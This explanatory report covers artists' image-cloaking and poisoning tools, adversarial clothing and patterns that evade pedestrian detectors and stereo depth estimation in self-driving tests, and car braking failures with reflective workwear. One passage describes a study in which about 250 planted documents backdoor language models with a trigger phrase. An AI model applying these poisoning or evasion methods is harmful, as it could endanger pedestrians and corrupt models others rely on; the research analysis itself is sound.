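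Nightshade's lead author, Shawn Shan, told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that if companies filter out poisoned pictures, "we also win", because they then leave the artist's work alone. LightShed weakens that argument because a company could use it to clean the pictures and then train on them. Its developers say they published it to prompt better defences.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that LightShed failed to remove Mist effectively. But general-purpose image models, which millions of people already have for other reasons, may make specialised removal tools unnecessary. In 87% to 100% of paired comparisons, people judged pictures made after cleaning with OpenAI's GPT-4o truer to the intended subject than those made after cleaning with LightShed or with Hönig and colleagues' best-known method.

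According to Glaze's website, the tool is "not a permanent solution," and a future algorithm could expose work that Glaze once protected. The site's list of known attacks includes IMPRESS and the method by Hönig and colleagues, but not LightShed.

### Can poisoned pictures get into a car?

An artist's altered picture could affect a car only if someone scraped it, left the alterations intact and trained a model on it, and the resulting error persisted in the finished car's pedestrian detection. Driving images usually aren't scraped from the web. Engineers collect them with cameras mounted on vehicles, and people or specialised software mark the position of each pedestrian. A cloaked portrait on a social network therefore has no obvious way into the training data.

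Nightshade's edits are also poorly suited to poisoning a pedestrian detector. Nightshade computes them against an image generator's encoder, the part that turns pictures into vectors. A detector trained from scratch only on driving footage has a different encoder, so the edits would have to work on a model they weren't designed for. Nightshade also relies on captions that describe what a picture shows, while the detector's labels mark where a person is.

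The separation isn't complete, though. Hasan and colleagues' pedestrian detector learned mainly from web and surveillance pictures. Web pictures are useful to developers because they show a much wider range of people than one company's test cars will record.

Shared encoders could also make it easier for the effects of poisoned pictures to reach a safety system. Training a large vision model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start with someone else's encoder, add a few layers for their own task and train only those. Shan and colleagues explain in their Fawkes paper that the original layers stay unchanged, so what they learned carries over. If an encoder learned from billions of scraped pictures and captions, a mistake in it could affect many products at once, including some whose developers never used scraped pictures themselves. Training the whole encoder further on clean driving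 footage would probably correct some of these mistakes, but a developer who freezes the encoder can't correct them this way.

Nightshade measured what image generators drew when given a word, so its results don't show that artists' pictures can impair a car's safety system, which has to recognize what is in a scene. Even if a poisoned generator draws a cat for "dog", an image encoder used with it may still tell the two apart. Poisoning could affect a car more directly if the carmaker used a generator to produce training pictures of rare events, such as someone in a wheelchair crossing at night. A poisoned word could then produce pictures that don't match their labels. Staff would easily notice a cat in place of a wheelchair, but they might miss subtler errors.

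Other people could also use the tool for purposes unrelated to art. Keegan mentions the Nightshade team's example of a company poisoning "luxury cars" so that generators draw Teslas. Shan accepted that there might be "some collateral damage" but thought it was worth giving artists a way to fight back. He was talking about companies exploiting the tool and didn't discuss safety systems.

### How much poison would it take?

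In the Nightshade team's tests, the number of poisoned samples needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the chosen subject, at about 2% of them. A larger dataset with more pictures of that subject is therefore safer, because an attacker has to supply more poisoned ones. Size would give no protection if the attack needed only a fixed number of samples.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found the second pattern in language models (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size,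 although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that both rules applied to pictures of pedestrians:

| Clean pictures of pedestrians | Poison needed at a 2% share | Poison needed at a fixed count | Fixed count as a share of clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 250 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 0.25% |
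| 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 250 | 0.0025% |

With 5,000 clean pictures, the share rule is easier for an attacker to meet than the fixed-count rule. With ten million, the share rule requires 200,000 poisoned pictures, far more than artists are likely to contribute by accident for a subject as common as a pedestrian. Under the fixed-count rule, one determined person could still prepare all 250 in an afternoon.

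The share rule seems the better guide to artists' tools. The language models learned a response to a phrase that almost never appears in ordinary text, so adding clean text didn't counteract it. Clean pictures of pedestrians do counteract poisoned ones, which may be why Nightshade needs more poisoned images as the training data grows. The planted documents were also visibly odd, with random text after the phrase, while Nightshade's edits must be nearly invisible. Finally, a detector learns to find people from images with boxes drawn around them, whereas a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for larger models or more complicated behaviour.

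An attack using a rare visual signal would match their experiment more closely. Someone might add training pictures in which every person carrying a certain symbol is unlabeled, hoping that a detector would learn to ignore people with that symbol. Few clean pictures would contain the symbol, so a large dataset might offer little protection. Unlike the use of Fawkes, LowKey, Glaze or Nightshade, this would be a deliberate attack on the detector by someone able to influence its labels.

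### Content filters and descriptions for blind people

Content filters and software that describes pictures to blind users both examine picture files as people upload them. An edited picture can therefore reach either one as an evasion attack, without first getting into any training data.

The best evidence concerns AI-written descriptions, and it is fairly reassuring. While preparing their experiments, the Glaze team ran protected artworks through a captioning model and found that it could describe them correctly. They think this is because Glaze mainly changes style, while captions mainly describe content. Nightshade does alter the apparent content, but a captioning model often still named the true subject of pictures treated with it. The edits evidently don't transfer well to every model.

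"Often" still allows for errors that a blind user can't easily catch. The two teams also used captioning models from 2023 or earlier, and a newer description tool might share an encoder with the generator that an artist is trying to fool. The maker of a description tool could check whether it is affected with little effort, by running a few thousand treated pictures through it and comparing the descriptions with those of the originals.

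A cruder kind of poisoning uses false descriptions. Shan explained to Keegan that someone can post a picture of a cat with alt text, the written description that screen readers speak aloud, that calls it a dog. This would mislead blind visitors even if no AI company ever collected the picture. Nightshade's pictures work with accurate captions, so artists who use it have no reason to falsify the alt text.

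Whether these tools can fool a content filter probably depends on what the filter looks for. A filter that looks for nudity or weapons might be less vulnerable, since Glaze is designed to leave a picture's content unchanged. A filter that treats photographs more strictly than paintings might be more vulnerable, because Glaze can shift a realistic picture towards another style. Software that estimates age from a face might be too, because LowKey is designed to distort how software represents faces. These are inferences from how the tools work. Their makers' tests covered recognition, imitation and generation, and don't give an error rate for filters.

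Someone who wants to upload forbidden material can use the mathematics behind the four tools to attack the filter directly, much as a printed shirt targets a person detector. That is a better option than using any of the tools, and a platform has to prepare for it whether or not artists cloak their work.

### Searches for missing people

Face recognition can help find a missing person or identify someone who can't give their name. A cloak hinders these searches in the same way it hinders surveillance, because in both cases the software compares an image of a face with a stored set of images.

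LowKey's results suggest how large the effect on a missing-person search could be. A person would normally review the candidates, so the relevant measure is how often the right person appears in the top 50 matches. On Amazon's service, that rate fell from 95.4% to 2.4%. These figures are for a gallery in which every photo of the person was cloaked, and for the service as it was in early 2021.

When investigators know who is missing, a simple remedy is to use uncloaked photos. Relatives can supply originals from a phone, and a government may hold a passport picture. Fawkes was designed against a tracker with no direct access to the user's own photos, so it doesn't protect against a search that uses the family's originals. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' finding about a single uncloaked photo is good news for these investigators, though it is bad news for someone hiding from a stalker. Agencies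 could ask families for unedited files instead of copying pictures from social media.

The harder case is an unidentified person, such as a lost child too young to give a surname or an unconscious patient without papers. Nobody knows which family to ask for uncloaked photos, so photos online may be the only ones available to search. If a parent has cloaked every public photo of the child, the search could fail, though the child had no say in the cloaking. Newer recognition models reduce this risk because they tend to defeat old cloaks. An agency that finds no match should not assume that the person has no photos online, and could repeat the search with a different model.

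## Would clothing that fools a surveillance camera also fool a car?

The clothing might also fool a car, but several things have to go wrong together before anyone gets hurt. The pattern must work on the car's model too, and keep working through dozens of frames as the car approaches and the wearer grows larger in the image. Any other sensors on the car must also miss the wearer, or the software must give their readings too little weight. By the time the pattern fails, the car must be too close to stop. Until then, an attentive driver can prevent the crash.

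Researchers have demonstrated some of these conditions one at a time, but the evidence that they can combine to cause a collision comes from simulators. In one team's simulations, the car hit a pedestrian wearing a patterned T-shirt in nearly half of the runs.

### How late is too late?

Suppose the shopper in the patterned shirt steps out in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, and the car can slow by 8 m/s², which is hard braking. From the moment the brakes engage, it stops in

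$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{11.1^2}{2\times 8}\approx 7.7\ \text{m}$$

If the shirt hides the shopper until braking can start only 5 metres away, the car is still moving when it reaches them:

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^2-2ad}=\sqrt{11.1^2-2\times 8\times 5}\approx 6.6\ \text{m/s}\approx 24\ \text{km/h}$$

The software also needs time to confirm that an object is there. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) simulated a car with some settings from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Under those settings, the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, accepts an object only after four detections in a row. At 20 frames a second that takes about 0.2 seconds, and the car travels another 2.2 metres. The detector therefore has to start detecting the shopper when the car is around 10 metres away for it to stop in time.

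So a shirt that never fools the car within 10 metres can still cause a crash, and one that works only at close range may be harmless because the car is already braking. Many clothing tests are therefore hard to apply to cars. Hu and colleagues, for example, filmed wearers from two metres away.

### Patterns on unfamiliar detectors

The best evidence on whether a pattern designed against one detector also fools others comes from Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*. They printed patterns on 72 by 50 centimetre sheets of paper, had people hold them, and photographed the people at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. A pattern designed against YOLOv5 made that detector miss 74% of people, averaged over the distances. On six other detectors the figure ranged from 26% to 63%, compared with 4% to 19% for a sheet of random coloured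 blocks.

The team then designed a pattern against two versions of another detector, Mask R-CNN, together. It did much better on models it wasn't designed against, hiding people from five of them 75% to 87% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which detector a car uses can therefore improve their chances by designing against a couple of models they do have. But these were general-purpose detectors, and the test on those five used a flat sheet of paper. A pattern is harder to keep effective on a shirt.

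*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch designed to also fool detectors it was not made for. It interferes with three stages of detection by lowering the person score, pushing the box away from the person, and disrupting the step that removes overlapping boxes. The researchers made a patch against each of eight detectors, pasted the patches onto photographs, and tested each patch on all eight. If a detector's results without a patch count as 100, every combination of patch and detector scored below 45 on one standard set of pedestrian photographs and below 30 on another.

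The paper presents this as a danger to autonomous driving, but its physical trials with a worn patch were done only 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera. A car at 40 km/h covers 1.5 metres in about 0.14 seconds. The physical trials therefore provide almost no evidence about braking, though the digital results are relevant to whether the attack transfers.

A pattern can also appear to transfer when something simpler is responsible. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues hid their false stop sign inside a picture of a red camellia, using YOLOv5 as a stand-in for the car's model. YOLOv5 reported a stop sign in 32.6% of test images with the treated flower and 0.7% with the plain one, so the computed pattern had a large effect on that model. The simulated car ran a different model, Simlingo. When one pedestrian stood still by the road, Simlingo reported a stop sign 18.2 times per run for the treated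 flower, 19.2 times for the plain flower and 10.1 times for an ordinary shirt. The computed pattern therefore added nothing measurable on Simlingo. The paper concludes that the attack transferred, but only the resemblance between a red flower and a red sign seems to have carried over.

None of these tests included a carmaker's own detector. Some patterns made to fool surveillance models would probably also fool some cars, but the success rate on any particular car is unknown.

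### Staying hidden during the approach

Older patterns fade with distance, partly because their designers simulated distance badly. They simply shrank the picture of the pattern. In reality, haze shifts its colours towards those of the sky, the lens and sensor blur it, and the camera's software then adjusts contrast and sharpness. Cheng and colleagues modelled all three. For haze, an object's colour *I* at distance *d* becomes

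$$I_d = I\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where *S* is the colour of the sky and *β* depends on how hazy the air is. To set the model's 15 adjustable numbers, the team photographed printed pictures at distances from 4 to 40 metres.

More realistic images revealed another problem. Only coarse shapes are visible at long range, and the coarse shapes that fool a detector at 40 metres differ from those that fool it at 4. The team therefore used coarse shapes mainly to fool the detector at long range and fine detail to fool it up close. Clothes with the resulting pattern hid their wearers from YOLOv5 in 76% of photographs from the front and back and 61% from the side, averaged over the seven distances. Clothes made by one of Hu and colleagues' methods did so in 37% and 46%, and ordinary clothes almost never did.

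The distances matter more than the averages. Beyond about 41 metres, the detectors couldn't reliably find anyone, whatever they wore, so the new clothes work across nearly the whole range in which a car could first detect a pedestrian. But the tests used still photos taken with phones, with one wearer in each of three trials.

A car's software combines frames, which can help or harm the person in the shirt. It helps if the car detected the person before the shirt took effect, because under the Apollo settings the tracker drops an object only after six misses in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a shirt that hid its wearer in 70% of frames would cause six straight misses in only 12% of six-frame runs (0.7⁶), while one that worked in 98% of frames would do so in 89%.

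The tracker works against a shopper whom the car has never detected, because it needs four detections in a row. At a 76% miss rate, the chance of detecting the shopper in all of any four consecutive frames is about 1 in 300. A car travelling at 40 km/h records 54 frames as it goes from 40 metres away to 10, and the tracker would pick up the shopper in that time only about one time in eight. These figures are a rough guide at best, because consecutive frames look alike and real misses therefore cluster. They do show why an average success rate can't be read directly as a chance of being hit.

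Event cameras respond faster than ordinary cameras because each pixel reports a change in brightness within microseconds. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* that a car at 60 km/h moves half a metre in the 30 milliseconds between ordinary frames. They computed a black-and-white pattern to fool a detector trained on driving recordings, printed it on paper and assembled the pieces into a suit. They then recorded people moving in the suit with a fixed event camera, and counted a success when the detector failed to find the person in a short sequence.

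| Detection threshold | Success indoors | Success outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.3% | 46.0% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.1% | 1.4% |

The detector's average precision for the suit indoors was 0.0% at every threshold, so the extra boxes at very low thresholds must have come with too many false alarms, or fitted the wearer too badly, to be much use for braking. The detector also performed poorly on ordinary clothes, with average precision between 9% and 19%.

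A patterned T-shirt would probably seldom fool this detector. In digital tests at a threshold of 0.25, the pattern succeeded 4.7% of the time when it covered only the upper body, 21.9% when it covered only the legs, and 63.1% when it covered the upper body, arms and legs.

### Testing the whole car

A detector can make many errors without changing how a car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues first showed this with stop signs. They printed signs with published patterns designed to hide them from detectors, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then used those rates in a simulation of a car with a tracker, a planner and controls. The detectors missed the signs about 45% of the time on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign.

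The patterns hid signs at distances where this didn't prevent the simulated car from stopping in time. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One pattern often hid its sign beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames, which was early enough for the car to stop.

The team traced part of the problem to how designers practise. An object of height *L* at distance *D* has a height in the image of

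$$s=\frac{fL}{D}$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length. For a car approaching at a steady speed, the number of frames in which the object has size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so most frames show it small. Earlier designers had given every size equal weight. Wang, Luo and colleagues weighted the sizes as a moving car would encounter them, and left out distances at which braking was already too late. Their new patterns raised the rate at which the car ran the signs by about 70 percentage points.

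The paper's abstract says that earlier designs had no effect on driving, but this applies only to the stop signs. A later part of the paper tests the T-shirt pattern that Xu and colleagues published in 2020, and the simulated car hit its wearer in 47% of runs. With a redesigned pattern the figure was 82%. Speed made a large difference:

| Car's speed | Distance needed to stop | Collisions with the 2020 pattern | Collisions with the redesigned pattern |
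|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | about 10 m | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | about 15 m | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | about 20 m | 80% | 97% |

Each percentage is based on 30 runs, ten with each of three versions of YOLO. The paper gives the two longer stopping distances, and the 10-metre figure is calculated assuming the same braking rate, about 6 m/s².

The detectors missed the wearer of the redesigned shirt less than 3% of the time within 10 metres, but 75% to 89% of the time between 15 and 20 metres. At the higher speeds, the car needed to brake in that longer range, so the detectors found the pedestrian too late.

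These collision rates probably overstate the danger from a real shirt. The researchers had full access to each detector and pasted the pattern onto video rather than filming someone in a printed shirt. *AdvReal* (2025) notes that wrinkles, changing light and differences between people make patterns on clothing less effective. The simulated car also had neither a driver nor lidar to check its camera against.

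In *Driving into Danger*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2023) attacked Transfuser, a complete driving program, in the open-source simulator CARLA. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the aim was to make the car speed up until it hit a pedestrian in patterned clothing. They criticise the set-up because the pedestrian stood motionless in the middle of the road, facing the car, which kept the pattern unrealistically large and steady in the camera's view. Someone crossing the road would usually be side-on and moving. The study is still notable because Transfuser combines camera images with lidar.

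Other parts of a car's software can sometimes override a fooled model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed patterns on the road in the CARLA driving simulator to make three driving programs stop or steer out of their lane. The stopping patterns worked on all three. The steering patterns fooled the models in two of the programs, but the cars stayed in their lanes. When a model's planned path pointed too far from the next GPS waypoint, a simple rule steered the car towards the waypoint instead. In one program, the steering attack succeeded only after the researchers switched that rule off.

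That protection is unlikely to help the shopper. A GPS route shows where the road goes, so the car can use it to reject a false left turn, but it doesn't show who is crossing. The car would need another source of information to detect a pedestrian it had missed.

In Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' experiment, the shirts created a false stop sign and didn't hide anyone. Two pedestrians walking alongside the car stopped it in five out of ten runs. A single pedestrian never stopped it, whether standing or walking, and neither did two pedestrians standing still. Size was one reason. The car did stop when the researchers enlarged a single pedestrian until the print was as big as a real stop sign.

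Two moving pedestrians also stopped the car in three runs out of ten when they wore the plain flower, and in one out of ten when they wore ordinary shirts. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the computed pattern and three with the plain flower could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.65 on Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The difference between two pedestrians wearing the pattern and one is more convincing (*p* ≈ 0.03). The experiment is good evidence that an error must persist to change a car's driving, but poor evidence that the computed pattern was responsible for the stops.

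### Lidar, radar and a second camera

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Ordinary ink changes a shirt's colours but not the wearer's shape, so both sensors would probably still detect the person. However, of the clothing studies above, only the attack on Transfuser involved lidar, and none involved radar. A second type of sensor doesn't guarantee safety either, since Long and colleagues made a heated shirt that also fooled thermal cameras.

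A working sensor helps only if the software acts on its data. Transfuser learned during training how to combine lidar with camera images, but it may not have learned to rely on the lidar when the two disagree. *AD$^2$* (2026) tested Transfuser and a similar program, Interfuser, in simulation while disturbing their camera images. Their driving scores, which combine progress along the route with penalties for infractions, fell by up to 99%, even though both programs also had lidar. Those attacks affected the whole image, which a garment can't do, but they show that a program with two kinds of sensor may depend heavily on one.

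Wang, Luo and colleagues expect that checking a camera's pedestrian detections against lidar would make collisions harder, but not impossible, to cause. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work on physical objects that evade lidar. Cars that rely on cameras alone, including Tesla's recent models, don't have this check.

Some cars and robots use a second camera instead. Stereo software matches points between two images taken side by side, and the sideways shift between matching points gives the distance:

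$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

Here *Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *d* the shift. Stripes cause trouble because each one looks like the next. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a person 10 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If their stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels fit the images almost as well, which would put the person 15 or 7.5 metres away. The longer estimate could delay braking, and the shorter one could cause unnecessary braking.

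University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, all of which had this weakness. In the driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team ran some of the tests with a real vehicle at a closed facility, which is stronger evidence than a simulation. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says ordinary repeating objects such as fences can have the same effect, so the problem can occur without an attacker.

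A striped jumper won't necessarily confuse a car. The Florida researchers found that a small pattern in the right place can be enough, but *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that simply repeating a design inside a small patch did almost nothing. The software estimated that the patch was 7.1 metres away when it was 7 metres away. The spacing and arrangement evidently matter, and a garment's stripes also bend with the body.

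Larger, purpose-made textures are more worrying. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes covering an object in a texture that makes it appear as far away as its background. Such textures caused a full driving-perception system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. A person might be able to wear a full suit with a similar texture, though cloth would make it harder to keep the two cameras' views consistent.

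### Shirts on real roads

In the documented case of robotaxis reacting to clothing, the shirt had an ordinary picture of a stop sign on it. Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, wore it as he stepped out from behind parked cars, and a Waymo car stopped. Some viewers objected that the car might have stopped because a pedestrian was entering the road. According to Carscoops, Carr repeated the test from the sidewalk and a car stopped again. CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* adds that the car drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt, so it more likely stopped for the sign than for him.

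Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Lidar and radar can detect a person standing there, but they are less able to correct this kind of error because a sign's content is visual. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) reports that no actual harm occurred, but an unnecessary stop can be dangerous if a vehicle behind doesn't react in time.

There is much less evidence on how computed patterns affect commercial cars. Wang, Luo and colleagues left systems such as Tesla's to future work and said that the effect on real vehicles remained unclear. Clothing without an adversarial pattern can affect the braking systems of ordinary cars. Motor1 reports that in night tests by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, some of these systems failed to detect pedestrians in plain reflective clothing.

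The collisions in the clothing studies above all happened in simulators, and those studies cite no real crash that anyone has traced to an adversarial garment. This is only weak reassurance, because the researchers were testing patterns, not examining crash records. An investigator could also easily overlook the cause, since a detection failure caused by a shirt would look much like one caused by darkness or an ordinary software error. To establish that the shirt was responsible, the investigator would need the car's recorded images and detection scores, and would have to show that the same software would have detected the same person in plain clothes.

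## How do real braking systems respond to high-visibility clothing?

Reflective clothing makes people much easier for drivers to see at night, but some cars' automatic braking works worse when a pedestrian wears it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and ADAC, a German motoring club, have both found this with production cars. In the IIHS tests, two of the three cars never slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its arms and legs.

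People wear high-visibility clothing to be seen, and nobody designed it to fool a machine. Some have little choice about wearing it. German employers must supply it to people who work in public traffic, according to DGUV's *Lass Dich sehen!* (2020), a leaflet from the country's statutory accident insurers. The tests also provide evidence from complete cars with working brakes, which the simulations of patterned shirts could not.

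### Three cars and four outfits

Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested the 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark while an adult-sized dummy crossed its path at right angles. The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black trousers with a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The jacket was a Proviz running jacket, according to the retailer Galaxus. The layout of the strips was similar to that on road workers' clothing, which is usually orange or yellow rather than black.

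Light towers lit the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux, the last being the level that US federal guidance recommends. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each combination. These are the Honda and Mazda results with low beams, where 100% would be a full stop:

| Car | Added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
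|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Across all four outfits, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, so these rates don't measure the effect of reflective clothing. Both cars also did badly when the dummy wore plain black, especially without street lighting. In that case, high beams raised the Honda's average speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

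The effect of the strips is clearest in runs that differ only in the strips. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black and not at all when strips were added to the black clothes. The strips therefore removed a response the car would otherwise have had. The Honda's results at 10 and 20 lux suggest the same effect. Its result without street lighting doesn't show the strips' effect, because on low beams it didn't slow for any outfit.

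The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of light, and in that run it still slowed by more than 80%. So a production car from the same model year could handle clothing that the other two could not.

The Honda's failure is more surprising because IIHS had rated its night braking "advanced". The Subaru had the highest rating, "superior", and IIHS had not rated the Mazda's night braking. The dummies in the standard rating test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a car can earn a good rating without being tested on reflective strips.

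Some of the other results are hard to explain. The Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda did better with the jacket than with black clothes below 20 lux but worse at 20 lux. Chance may explain part of this. The Subaru's single collision was 2% of its trials, which implies about 50 runs per car, or roughly four for each combination of clothing and light. That is too few for the difference between 33% and 32% to be meaningful. But chance is unlikely to explain why the Honda and Mazda never slowed for the strips at any of the three light levels.

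Night braking in general improved between 2019 and 2025, though not enough. Streetsblog USA's *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking still flawed at night* (2025) describes a 25 mph road test in which every car avoided at least one collision in six night runs. In the same organisation's 2019 test, no car could reliably avoid any.

### Six newer cars in Germany

IIHS called for further research on the safety equipment that road workers wear. In October 2026, ADAC published results for standard workwear and children's clothing in *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), or "ADAC study shows dangerous safety gap in emergency braking assistants". ADAC tested six current cars in the dark: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra.

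All six cars stopped in time for an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*, reports that almost all of them reacted too late or not at all when the dummy wore standard reflective workwear. WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026) reports that every car responded reliably to a child dummy in dark clothes, but almost all failed when the dummy had reflective clothes and a school bag.

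Only the Mercedes detected a child in reflective clothing who ran into the road from behind a parked car, and it avoided the collision. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026) goes further than the two German reports and says the Mercedes responded properly in every case.

ADAC based its procedure on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, but set a separate reference speed for each car. Hesse warns that the results are therefore not directly comparable between cars, which weakens any claim that the Mercedes is better than the Tesla by a particular amount. The different speeds matter less for the main finding, which compares each car's response to reflective clothing with its own response to dark clothing, as long as ADAC kept the car's speed the same for both.

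The child test has a different weakness because it added the reflective clothes and the school bag at the same time. A bag changes the outline of a small body and may have its own reflectors. The reports don't describe a run with the bag and dark clothes, which would separate the two effects. The adult results are easier to interpret because they compare one reflective garment with another.

### Why might reflectors hide a person?

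Neither organisation has established the cause. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users rather than the sensors. The software apparently doesn't reliably label people in certain reflective clothing as pedestrians. If so, carmakers could fix many existing cars with a software update. Kidd and Spivey write that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms "too brittle" to handle variations in how pedestrians look at night.

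The position of the reflectors seems to matter. ADAC's cars stopped for a vest, which covers the torso, but mostly failed to stop for full workwear. In the US, the Mazda slowed for the jacket but not for strips on the arms and legs. Auto24 reports that low-set reflectors caused the failures in ADAC's tests, which fits both results. The Honda fits less well, because it didn't respond to the jacket either.

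Strips on moving joints are meant to help human drivers, who quickly recognise the rhythm of a walking body even when they can't see the body. Kidd, who led the US study, says the moving strips "probably confounded" the cars' sensors. A detector that works mainly from single images would get little benefit from the rhythm and would have to find a person in a few bright bars, with much of the body between them dark.

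Two explanations seem plausible, though neither team tested them. A retroreflective surface sends light back towards its source, so strips in the headlights can be far brighter than the cloth around them. The camera might then darken the whole image so much that the body no longer shows. Alternatively, the software may have learned that bright bars near the ground belong to marker posts, barriers and signs, which a car should drive past without braking. The camera's recorded images would help to distinguish these explanations. If a person can easily see the dummy's body in them, the problem is more likely to be in the software's classification.

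Using dummies also adds some uncertainty. Strips on the joints highlight a dummy's movement, which is its least lifelike feature, so a car might respond better to a real walker. Testing this with real people would be unsafe.

The carmakers may know more. IIHS said manufacturers were already working on night performance in response to its tougher ratings, but neither its announcement nor the reports by WinFuture, Hesse and Auto24 include a manufacturer's reply about reflective clothing.

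### Is reflective clothing still worth wearing?

ADAC strongly advises pedestrians to keep wearing high-visibility clothing. In its announcement, IIHS calls on some carmakers to adjust their systems but doesn't advise pedestrians on whether to wear it. IIHS president David Harkey called it "untenable" that clothes people wear for safety might make them harder for a car to recognise.

The case for reflective clothing is based on what drivers can see. Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*, a German state's advice page for parents, cites ADAC Foundation figures that a driver in the dark can see a person in dark clothes from 25 metres, in light clothes from 40 metres and in reflective clothes from 140 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time. At that speed, a driver who first sees someone at 25 metres can't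 stop in time, while one who could see them from 140 metres has about 100 metres, or seven seconds, in which to notice them and still stop.

Automatic braking matters only when the driver fails to react. Let *h* be the chance of that, and *b* the chance that the car then brakes in time by itself. Reflective clothing is the safer choice if

$$h_{\text{refl}}\,(1-b_{\text{refl}})<h_{\text{dark}}\,(1-b_{\text{dark}})$$

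In the worst case, automatic braking never works for reflective clothing (*b*<sub>refl</sub> = 0). Reflective clothing would then have to cut drivers' failures by more than half to be worthwhile if automatic braking would save half of the dark-clothed pedestrians whom drivers miss, and by more than 90% if it would save 90% of them.

For now, the advice to wear reflective clothing at night looks sound. IIHS's earlier research found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. Someone who wears reflective clothing at night therefore loses very little of the protection these systems provide, and drivers can see them from more than five times as far away. Many cars on the road also have no such system.

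The balance could shift as night braking improves. All six of ADAC's cars braked for the child in dark clothes, and if that became normal on real roads, the second case above would be closer to the truth. A distracted driver in one of the five cars other than the Mercedes might already be less dangerous to a child in a dark coat than to one in reflective gear. That isn't a reason to buy the dark coat, because parents can't choose which driver their child meets. It does give carmakers a reason to fix the fault before their systems get much better at everything else. An ordinary vest looks like a good choice for adults, since all six cars stopped for it.

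### Accidental and deliberate confusion

Reflective workwear and adversarial clothing can both cause a car not to brake for someone in plain view. An adversarial pattern comes from a deliberate search for designs that fool the software, whereas reflective strips fool it by accident because they make people look unlike the pedestrians it handles well.

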